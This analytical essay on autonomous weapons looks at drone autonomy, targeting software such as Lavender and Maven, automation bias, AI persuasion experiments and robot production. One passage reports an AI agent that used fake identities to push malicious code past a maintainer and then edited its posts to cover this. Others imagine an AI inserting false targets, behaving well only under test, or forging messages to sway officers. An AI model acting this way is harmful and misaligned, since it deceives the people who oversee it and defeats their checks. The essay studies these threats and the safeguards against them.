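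Russia attacked Kyiv heavily on 2 December. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that electronic defences over the city were blocking both satellite navigation and radio control, so the Shaheds were hitting the capital virtually "at random" on their own guidance (UNN's *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system* (2026)). According to his account in tv3.lt's *Rusai griebėsi naujos taktikos*, a Shahed running its standard program keeps searching until its fuel runs out if it can't see the target, while one running a different guidance program may attack almost anything. He said this on the day of the attack, probably before anyone had examined much of the wreckage, and he was also explaining why so many drones had got through. Still, his account fits Lee's, and it shows a harmful side effect of jamming, which cuts off operators who might have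 noticed a mistake.

In July 2023, the head of the company that makes Russia's Lancet attack drone denied that it contained any AI. Late that year, a Russian military expert said on television that the drone now locked onto targets without any input from an operator. In early 2024, Forbes analysed videos in which the drone locked on and then hit a pile of debris instead of the target, and concluded that Russia had switched the feature off, according to Focus.ua's *У дронах "Ланцет" не працює наведення за допомогою ШІ*. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian drones, thought the defence ministry wanted to promote the Lancet as a wonder weapon, according to Adevărul's *Dronele kamikaze rusești Lancet acționate de Inteligența Artificială nu sunt prea... inteligente*.

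### Who says these weapons aren't autonomous?

The people who make and study these drones often deny that full autonomy exists. Azhnyuk told NPR that his company's drones are "just sort of calculators", and no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, pointed out in 2025 that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving cars without making one that people could trust. The computers that small drones can carry are also far less powerful than those in data centres.

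Some of the disagreement is about what "fully autonomous" means. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said it was too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons, since operators would still be needed in the short and medium term. He said that even if the link failed, an operator could first guide the drone to the right area, and the drone then "begins searching for and identifying" the target independently. That is almost exactly the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Engineers seem to reserve "fully autonomous" for a machine that understands its mission and needs no human at all. Nothing meets that standard, including the Zaporizhzhia drone, a crude device with a list of shapes. But definitions like the ICRC's depend only on who or what selects the target, and even a crude device can select one.

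Others in the same article described their own products more narrowly. Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, said that her company's drones compare camera images with a map to correct their final approach, and that a human should make the final decision. Correcting the approach this way is steering, and I see no reason to call it autonomous under any of the definitions.

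Outsiders can rarely check such claims. A drone that follows a truck marked by its operator and a drone that picks its own truck can have the same body, camera and computer, and differ only in the software and in what the operator did. Film of the strike doesn't show the difference either, because both drones dive in the same way. Ukrainian intelligence has also found an Nvidia computer inside a modernised Shahed, but United24 Media reported only that it is "believed" to allow target recognition. The computer proves that Russia could run such software, but not that it did so on a particular flight. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators knew more only because nobody had encrypted the computer, and Russia can easily start doing so.

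Companies and armies also have reasons to shade the truth in both directions. Autonomy sells drones and frightens enemies, but it also attracts lawyers.

### The disputed firsts

The best-known claim of a first autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2021, a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council said that forces loyal to the government in Tripoli had hunted retreating fighters of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, using drones and other weapons. These included the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". News outlets reported that a robot had hunted humans for the first time, and in 2024 Computer Weekly still mentioned the attack as a possible first.

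The panel didn't say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had been in autonomous mode during an attack. STM's chief executive said in 2021 that the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code, but there is no comparable public evidence from Libya. The report is decent evidence that a company had built such a weapon and that an army had it in the field, but weak evidence that it killed people by itself.

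A Ukrainian drone maker has since claimed an earlier first than Zaporizhzhia. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report, the company sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. This one-off battlefield test reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, though the journal adds "if true". If the account is accurate, the test resembles the toy example of one operator with ten drones, except that the people who launched these drones had chosen a place where they expected only enemy soldiers.

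### What armies have ordered

The most advanced large American programme is Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's name for uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. On 17 June 2026, the Air Force ordered two competing prototypes into production, one from General Atomics and one from Anduril. It wants more than 150 jets by the end of the decade at about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35. The first two had reached a base in Nevada by late September. In an October test, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave one of the jets broad tactical orders in flight, and its software carried them out.

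The Air Force describes the uncrewed jets as semi-autonomous. Planners have talked of pairing two with each crewed fighter, which would leave one pilot for three aircraft. The jets would still need all the usual mechanics, armourers and controllers, so the reduction in staff would be modest. The software can change much faster than the aircraft. One prototype switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight, so a later update could let the software make more decisions without any visible change to the jet.

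The Pentagon has had less success fielding cheap drones in large numbers. In August 2023, it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had reportedly received only hundreds by the deadline. A later programme, Drone Dominance, set aside about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. Most of these would need a pilot, so the programme alone would increase the number of people needed. The department seems aware of this problem, and in January 2026 it opened a $100 million competition for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. If the software works, it would do more to reduce the number of people needed than the drones themselves.

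Golden Dome is a planned American missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. That May, he said it would cost about $175 billion and be working within about three years, though critics have since said it is moving too slowly. The plan includes interceptors in space that would hit missiles soon after launch. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so people would probably have to approve the rules for firing in advance. The system would be a larger, faster counterpart to the Navy's Phalanx gun, aimed at enemy missiles, and would replace a fairly small number of air-defence crews.

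China has made the boldest claim about how few people can control a drone swarm. In January 2026, state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones, with software that lets the drones plan their own routes when someone jams them. Nobody has independently verified the demonstration. Even if it was real, planning a route is a different task from choosing a target. One soldier could not meaningfully approve 200 attacks individually, since at five seconds each it would take almost 17 minutes. The soldier would have to approve all the attacks at once or let the swarm attack without approval.

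Israel makes Harpy, but its most discussed recent systems are a different kind of automation, software that proposes targets to people. In Europe, the German company Helsing announced in February 2025 that it would sell 6,000 AI-enabled attack drones to Ukraine, on top of an earlier order for 4,000. The European Commission's defence plan of October 2025 calls for a shared anti-drone network, with a first version by the end of 2026 and the full network by the end of 2027.

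Russia may change the most in the near term, because its approach is the cheapest. Lee expects it to make more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to build AI into them. President Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as that year. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will lead militaries to remove humans from targeting completely. Azhnyuk explained those incentives to NPR, saying that a side that refuses to let AI make decisions will lose to one that allows it, because people are too slow. That argument is strong for shooting down Shaheds but much weaker for a drone attacking a petrol station, because the target doesn't move.

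| System | Tasks the machine does | What people still do | Weapons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and missile defences in automatic mode | Finds, chooses, aims, fires | Switch it on, watch, switch it off | A few people supervise many shots |
| South Korean sentry guns | Finds | Approve fire, by the maker's account | Possibly several guns |
| Harpy | Finds, chooses, steers, attacks | Set the area, time and radar library, launch | Up to 18 on one truck |
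| Attack drone with terminal guidance | Steers the last few hundred metres | Find, choose, approve, fly most of the way | One drone per pilot |
| Newer Ukrainian interceptor | Flies, recognises the Shahed, steers in | Choose with one click, cancel if needed | Possibly several |
| Ground robot on a supply run | Carries the load | Drive it remotely, load and repair it | Usually one |
| Russian Molniya with target recognition | Finds and chooses within an area, steers, attacks | Choose the area and type of target, launch | About six in one attack, with nobody in contact |
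| Collaborative Combat Aircraft (in production) | Flies and carries out broad orders | Give the orders, maintain the jets | Perhaps two per fighter pilot |
| Chinese swarm (unverified) | Plans routes, copes with jamming | Unclear | More than 200 claimed |

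## Could an AI mislead or persuade the people who remain?

Most weapons in service in 2026 still have a person who chooses the target, approves the strike or can call it off. Whether that person protects anyone depends on what they can find out and what they are willing to refuse. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, may lead them to approve a bad strike when the software is wrong. An AI could also persuade them to do something they would otherwise have refused. The evidence on automation bias goes back decades and includes fatal accidents, while the best evidence on AI persuasion is only a couple of years old.

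### From sensor data to a proposed target

Decision-support systems analyze surveillance data to identify possible targets before a strike. Suppose a drone films a truck beside a rocket launcher on Monday, and a satellite photographs a similar truck next to a farmhouse on Wednesday. The software detects and labels the truck in each image. It then compares the new sighting with stored records, treats the two trucks as the same one, scores the match, and ranks the truck against other possible targets. An officer sees a point on a map marked something like "rocket crew vehicle, 91%", perhaps with a picture and a suggested weapon.

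The score can easily mislead. It may measure how much the second truck looks like the first, rather than the probability that anyone in it fires rockets. To estimate that, the officer would have to open the older footage, check how common that model of truck is in the area, and ask whoever has been watching the farm. These checks take time, and the software may have hundreds more targets waiting.

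The main American system, the Maven Smart System, combines image recognition with other intelligence data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps wasn't running an invasion at the time, so the comparison probably overstates the software's advantage. In the 2026 war on Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

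Many of those 2,000 people were support staff who never judged a target. But some compared reports, and a few might have noticed that the two trucks were different. An AI trying to insert a false target would have to deceive far fewer people in a cell of 20.

### A minute to decide

During the 2003 Iraq War, a Patriot crew mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The crew had about a minute to question its software, and its members could have been killed if they held fire and the software was right. British investigators found that the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew couldn't see the wider view of the airspace that other units had. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two Patriot accidents of that war partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones,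 and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge whether the Soviet early-warning system was right that five American missiles were on their way. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the story on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Petrov didn't trust the satellites behind the warning, which were new, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He phoned the radar stations, which should have detected the missiles coming over the horizon, and they had detected nothing. He still thought the odds of a real attack were about 50/50, but he reported a malfunction.

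Teaching crews to distrust their machines would not solve the problem. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Petrov was right to doubt his machine, but he was helped by a second source that didn't depend on the satellites.

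### Lavender

The most disputed decision-support system is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call described it in April 2024, relying on unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their report, Israel had previously reserved assassination for senior Hamas operatives whom it had thoroughly checked, but used Lavender to choose targets much more indiscriminately. According to the passage in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists and did not have to check why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, which could not distinguish a Hamas fighter from any other man.

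Another officer complained that "the targets never end. You have another 36,000 waiting." At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 36,000 targets in 200 hours. At half an hour each, the work would take 18,000 hours, or 75 analysts working eight hours a day for 30 days. A large army could find 75 analysts, though half an hour may be too little for a proper investigation and new names kept arriving. The Conversation reported that an intelligence officer had told Middle East Eye that having a human review every target was "not feasible at all". Whether it was feasible seems to have depended on how many people the army was prepared to assign and how fast it wanted to strike.

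The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality. The Washington Times (2024) quoted its statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", and that its analysts must verify each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, discusses the military's reply that Lavender is simply a database. These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because an army can require an independent check that its officers skip.

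Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. Drawing on later reporting by the Washington Post, they argue that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. That would be no more comforting, because whoever set the threshold would have decided thousands of cases at once, and the officers approving individual names could have changed little. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the army opens up its systems.

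Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect similar behaviour wherever decisions arrive faster than people can make them. They expect officers to approve targets in bundles, accept recommendations without the required checks, or quietly change the settings so that fewer decisions reach them. An officer who approves 50 targets with one click has formally approved each of them but has only looked at a summary. They think fast wars will force armies to let machines decide, because requiring human approval slows the machines down and gives only an illusion of control. This argument applies less to Gaza, where the Israeli army largely set its own pace.

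### Experiments on bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, responded to advice on identifying aircraft. Participants learned to tell friendly planes from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten more, with parts of the plane hidden. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then made a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

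They changed it 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. If knowledge caused these differences, a short introduction to AI could make an officer easier to sway than no introduction would.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier sample who had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the plane against a guide, the cadets followed the AI's advice in an estimated 8.3% of the rounds where it was wrong, compared with an estimated 18.2% for the comparison group. As a share of all rounds with these pictures, including those where the advice was correct, the figures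 were 3.9% and 9.0%.

The danger is even greater for people who start out right, since those whose first answer was wrong had no right answer to give up. In the practice rounds, cadets got 77% right and the public 52%. If their first answers were about as good in the real test, roughly one in nine cadets and one in three members of the public who had the right answer gave it up when the AI disagreed.

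Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would mean that officers ignore good warnings far more often than they fall for bad ones. That figure is probably much too high. The study defined following advice as switching to match it, so a cadet who was right from the start and had an AI that agreed would apparently count as rejecting it. The sample size supports this reading. The public answered 3,510 easy pictures (702 × 5), and four ninths of them, or 1,560, should have come with AI advice. The analysis contains 1,592 rounds, so it can't have been limited to those where the person and the AI first disagreed.

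These results are mildly encouraging about military training, but the cadets took a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. The public had taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between. Most importantly, participants could see the plane for themselves in the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, while an officer looking at a label on a map often can't see what it refers to.

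Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She trusts testing, training and clear procedures more. US Navy pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer controls the aircraft more safely than they could.

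That works for catapults because the computer has no goal that conflicts with the pilot's. In all these experiments the advice was wrong at random, whereas a misaligned AI could choose when to be wrong. It could propose accurate targets for months and then insert one false target when it mattered. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). That is sensible if the testing was reliable, but a system that behaved well only during testing would earn the same trust.

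### AI against champion debaters

A general AI model can both mislead the officer and argue with them. The best test of how well it argues is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supported the work. In the first three experiments, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

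The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, but the AI models shifted them 4.6 points further. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and random members of the public by 8.2. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

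The AI seems to have won by writing more. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive the conversation was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

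In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy discussions. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

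### A maintainer who refused

AISI has also recorded an AI agent trying to persuade someone who had a good reason to refuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in which several models made 122 attempts to break into a simulated computer network. In July one agent, based on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where maintainers must approve any change. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities, and used these identities to press one maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

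The fake identities are the most worrying detail, because a person deciding alone often looks to others for reassurance, and the agent invented those others. In a military setting, an AI could invent a second analyst who had supposedly checked the target too. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reported that security specialists responded by warning about approvals that rest on one person's judgement. Requiring a second approver would help only if somebody verified that the approver was a real person.

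We can't infer much from one refusal about how often people would refuse. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the safety filters that would normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent think it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent thought it was in a fictional test. AISI noticed the activity only when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

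### Would it work on a colonel?

The participants in these experiments had volunteered to talk to a stranger and were making low-stakes choices, such as whether to give away a pound, whereas an officer asked to break orders could lose a career or be shot. Officers also get most of their orders from people they know, often by voice, where an AI can't overwhelm them with text. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. But even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a trained debate champion, and software can hold thousands of conversations at once.

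Changing people's opinions might do little to change how they act. General Xu was convinced in 1989 that martial law was wrong, but he still passed on the order. The habit of obedience that helped massacres go ahead would also make soldiers less likely to mutiny if an AI asked them to.

In coups, officers seem to have cared more about which side the other officers would join. An AI would therefore do better to lie about the facts, for example by forging messages that the neighbouring barracks had already defected, like the false reports of defections in Moscow in 1991. Hackenburg's participants couldn't tell true claims from false ones, which is worrying here. But they had little reason to check, while a colonel deciding which side to join has a strong reason to phone the other barracks.

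An AI that tries to persuade officers also risks being reported. Suppose each officer it approaches has a 1% chance of going along, a 20% chance of reporting it, and otherwise does nothing. If the AI keeps approaching new officers, the chance that it recruits one before anyone reports it is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%. If each officer has only a 1% chance of reporting it, that rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an easy way to report strange requests, and officers' confidence that someone will take their reports seriously, matter a great deal.

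A plot that lasts months would be harder to carry out because the effect fades and the AI would have to keep talking to its recruits. But the fading offers no protection when the decision is ten minutes away. An AI adviser that can mislead a commander doesn't need anyone to break orders, which probably makes deceiving commanders more dangerous than mutiny.

### When one person is enough

The people in these cases who stopped something had a few advantages that the others lacked.

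| Person | Time to decide | Information from elsewhere | Risk in refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew, 2003 | About a minute | Very little | Their own lives, if the software was right |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Radar stations, his own doubts about the satellites | Losing missiles to a real attack |
| Lavender officers, as +972 reported | About 20 seconds | No duty to look at it | Unclear |
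| Software maintainer, 2026 | No deadline | The code itself | Almost none |

Independent information probably matters most. Extra minutes would not have helped Petrov much if he had spent them looking at the same red screen, and an officer who asks the AI to double-check its own target doesn't get an independent check. The information has to come from a camera, a radar or a person that the AI doesn't control. Getting it will become harder as armies feed everything into one system, which is what makes Maven useful to them.

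Authority to refuse does little good if a refused request goes to somebody else. The maintainer's refusal was final because the code could not be added without approval, but targeting software could pass a rejected strike to the next officer in seconds. A refusal needs to block the strike until someone has found out why the officer refused.

Keeping a few people in the process can therefore preserve much of the check, but the kind of approval officers described in Gaza preserves very little. It might catch a crude mistake, such as a target of the wrong sex, but hardly any deliberate deception. One officer with an hour to check the targets and a separate camera to check them with would be a better safeguard than ten who click through the same list.

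Giving people time to decide will be the hardest condition for armies to meet, because they buy these systems for speed. However, a strike on a building can usually wait.

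## How many people does it take to build and supply automated weapons?

Besides an officer to approve strikes, an automated weapon still needs people to repair it, arm it, keep it connected and build the next one. The US Air Force measures the work of its Predators and Reapers, propeller-driven attack drones, in combat air patrols. Each patrol keeps an aircraft over one area around the clock and takes about 170 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. A patrol by the larger Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, takes about 260, and some 160 of those analyse its images.

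The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists jobs for a little over 200 people. This may be higher than the estimate of 170 because it counts more of the managers and analysts whom several patrols share. Only 14 of the people are pilots, another 14 operate the sensors, and 77 do maintenance. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* adds weather forecasters and intelligence staff, and counts more than 30 Air Force career fields. The Air Force was then flying 60 patrols a day, which would take about 10,000 people at 170 per patrol.

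Automating the flying would remove few of the people a Reaper patrol needs. One planned upgrade would let a single pilot control up to six Reapers. Even if that cut the number of pilots by five sixths, a patrol would need only about 12 fewer people out of roughly 200, or 6%.

Automating the analysis would reduce staffing more. *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020) reported that Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, wanted algorithms to sort the raw video and send people only the objects worth looking at. The service had been trying to cut this work for years and was short of people. Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020) reported that it had 919 sensor operators for 1,277 posts in 2019, a shortfall of 28%. But analysts and sensor operators are also the people most likely to notice a bad strike.

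### The crew behind a small drone

Small drones need far fewer people each. A Ukrainian crew that flies small attack drones usually has three or four people: a pilot, a navigator, a technician who prepares and arms the drones, and often a driver. Other people repair damaged drones, change the radios when the enemy changes its jamming, and deliver new stock.

The need for people to supply and repair drones limits how much labor automation can save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew of four launches 20 drones a day and four more people supply and repair them, which makes 2.5 drones per person. Software then takes over all the flying, so the crew shrinks to two, who can now launch 100 drones a day. If supplying and repairing five times as many drones takes five times as many people, those four become 20, and the 22 people now launch about 4.5 drones each. Output per person has risen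 tenfold for the crew but has less than doubled for the whole unit.

### A satellite link with a speed limit

A weapon can also depend on people who never touch it. In the summer of 2026, Ukraine fielded many mid-range strike drones, which fly 50 to 200 km, beyond the range of most radio links. Their pilots control them through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, or Starshield, its military version. Overnight on 13 October, the connection started dropping whenever a terminal moved faster than about 100 mph (161 km/h).

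TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that the speed cap was lifted on 24 October. On 12 November, President Zelensky announced that the cap was back and was systematic, not a random fault, in a post that appears in Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026). By late November it reportedly applied only over land that Russia occupies.

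The most extreme claim about the cap's effect came from an unnamed Ukrainian official, who told Axios that failures rose over three days until 100% of missions to intercept Russian drones failed. SpaceX replied, "This is false. No changes have been made." Interfax-Ukraine's *Starshield restrictions cause all Ukrainian drone-interception missions to fail* reports both statements. The official wanted the restrictions lifted, so had reason to give the worst figure, and that figure can't have covered every interceptor. The Ukrainian company Wild Hornets says its ground-launched Sting was unaffected because its terminals don't move. The cap also barely affected short-range attack drones, which use ordinary radio.

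The damage to the mid-range strikes seems clearer. Military sources in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* described very heavy drone losses and cancelled missions. A Kyiv Post correspondent cited by TechRadar reported that, before the cap, these drones had cut Russian fuel deliveries by road in the occupied south and east by 60%. In UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations*, the Institute for the Study of War warns that further disruption could limit Ukraine's ability to counterattack.

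Nobody has admitted to ordering the cap:

- Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the US government controls Starshield.
- The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk ordered the slowdown himself after talking to members of the administration.
- Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, reported Reuters' sources as saying what the title says.
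- Secretary of State Marco Rubio called that false and said that Starlink's speed was Musk's decision. On 2 December he added that the Starshield contracts were not yet final and that the system was not yet in operation.
- Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon had issued no directives.

By December a senior NATO official still could not work out who was deciding, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026).

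Whoever set the speed cap had more power over these weapons than anyone in the crews, because one setting in a satellite network disrupted a whole campaign, whereas a pilot who refuses to fly grounds only one drone. That power is not clearly a safeguard. The cap also slowed the interceptors that protect Ukrainian power stations, and Zelensky said some Russian strikes got through because of it. SpaceX had used the same method against Russia in February, after Russian forces put Starlink terminals on attack drones. It made terminals in Ukraine reboot if they exceeded 90 km/h for two minutes, and let only approved terminals connect.

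A supplier can do this only while the weapon needs its service. Ukrainian firms are already adapting, and one has unveiled a satellite-controlled strike drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, just under the cap. Ukrainian forces have also reportedly used an Israeli satellite service for a high-value attack, though the service needs specialist operators. Software that finds its own targets is a more complete way around the supplier. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia had no link to cut, so no satellite company could have stopped them. Cutting off the supply of drones would have worked only before the launch.

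### How many robots do factories make?

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated world robot production in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
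| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

We can't conclude much from the fast growth in humanoids, because it is easier to double a few thousand robots than a few million. Today's humanoids can also do little useful work, so buyers mostly want them for research or marketing. Drone numbers have grown more slowly from a much larger base, but military demand is now increasing them. TechRadar reports that Ukraine alone plans to build 10 million drones in 2026.

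Good public figures on automation in weapons factories seem scarce. These factories are probably less automated than car plants, because an industrial robot pays for itself by repeating one job many thousands of times, and armies seldom buy jets or missiles in such numbers. Small drones sell in the millions, but their designs change often, which favours assembly by hand. Denain and Rivière note that production of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, began in artisan workshops and passed 2 million a year.

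Anduril, which makes one of the uncrewed jets the US Air Force has ordered, is trying to produce more per worker. In January 2025 it announced a large factory in Ohio that it said would create about 4,000 jobs and make tens of thousands of autonomous systems a year. At 40,000 a year, that would be about ten per worker. These figures are the company's plan, and they exclude everyone who makes the parts.

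Denain and Rivière think a robot factory could be built in China in six to nine months with unlimited money, though ten to twelve is more usual. They expect two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months in the US. Drone production is less constrained because, as Ukraine found, it can start in workshops before anyone builds a factory.

Humanoids face a tighter limit in their joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, one of the three main types, each year. A simple humanoid needs about six, so current output could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, around 30 times the number made in 2025, and fewer in practice because other industries need these gears too. But a reducer is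 much easier to make than a computer chip, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if demand surged.

### Ten million humanoids a year

Denain and Rivière also estimate how many people it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times as many as were made in 2025. They start from RoboFab, the American company Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory. Agility makes a few hundred humanoids a year there at most and hopes to reach 10,000. They assume it will reach only 60% of that, or 6,000 a year. This is about 0.09 per square foot, close to the output per square foot of car plants. Making 10 million a year would then require roughly 110 million square feet, or about 20 of Tesla's largest factories. Building these would take 40,000 construction workers, at 2,000 per factory.

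The staffing estimate is based on other industries. A battery factory employs about as many people as it took to build it, and a car plant employs two to three times as many as it took to build it. These ratios give an estimate of 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

The range may well be too low. RoboFab plans 500 staff, and at that ratio 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière note that RoboFab's figure would be above the car-plant range, and fairly point out that it ignores economies of scale. But those economies would have to cut staffing by a factor of six and a half to reach even the top of their range. At 120,000 staff, each worker would make 83 humanoids a year, compared with 12 at RoboFab if it reaches 6,000 a year.

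Neither figure includes the people who make gears, motors, sensors and steel, but both workforces are small for a project of this size. China or the US could find 120,000 people without much trouble, and hardly any of them would need to know what the robots were for.

### When robots make robots

All of that assumes human workers and managers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages of industrial change once AI can do their work. In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones. Software tells each of them what to do next and reorganises the factory based on what it learns. In the second, fully autonomous robot factories can together make every machine they contain. The last stage would be nanotechnology, with machines small enough to copy themselves as quickly as insects breed.

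They estimate that AI direction alone could raise physical output about tenfold, which they get by multiplying three gains:

- **Better workers (about 2 times).** The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and American labourers' pay ranges from $13 to $26 an hour.
- **Better-run firms (about 3 times).** The top firms are about three times as productive as the mean.
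- **More manual workers (about 2 times).** Office staff whom AI has replaced would move to manual jobs.

Multiplying these gains probably counts some of them twice, since the top firms may be so productive partly because they hire the best workers. Also, twice as many workers produce less than twice as much if the number of machines stays the same. Under a standard formula in which labour accounts for about 60% of output, they produce 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as much. If we drop the separate gain from better workers and use 1.5 for the doubled workforce, the total is 3 × 1.5, or about 4.5.

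Whichever number is right, this stage needs more people on the factory floor than today. It removes engineers and foremen, who understand what the factory is making, and adds labourers who may see only their next instruction. Fewer people would probably notice something wrong, though the labourers could still walk out.

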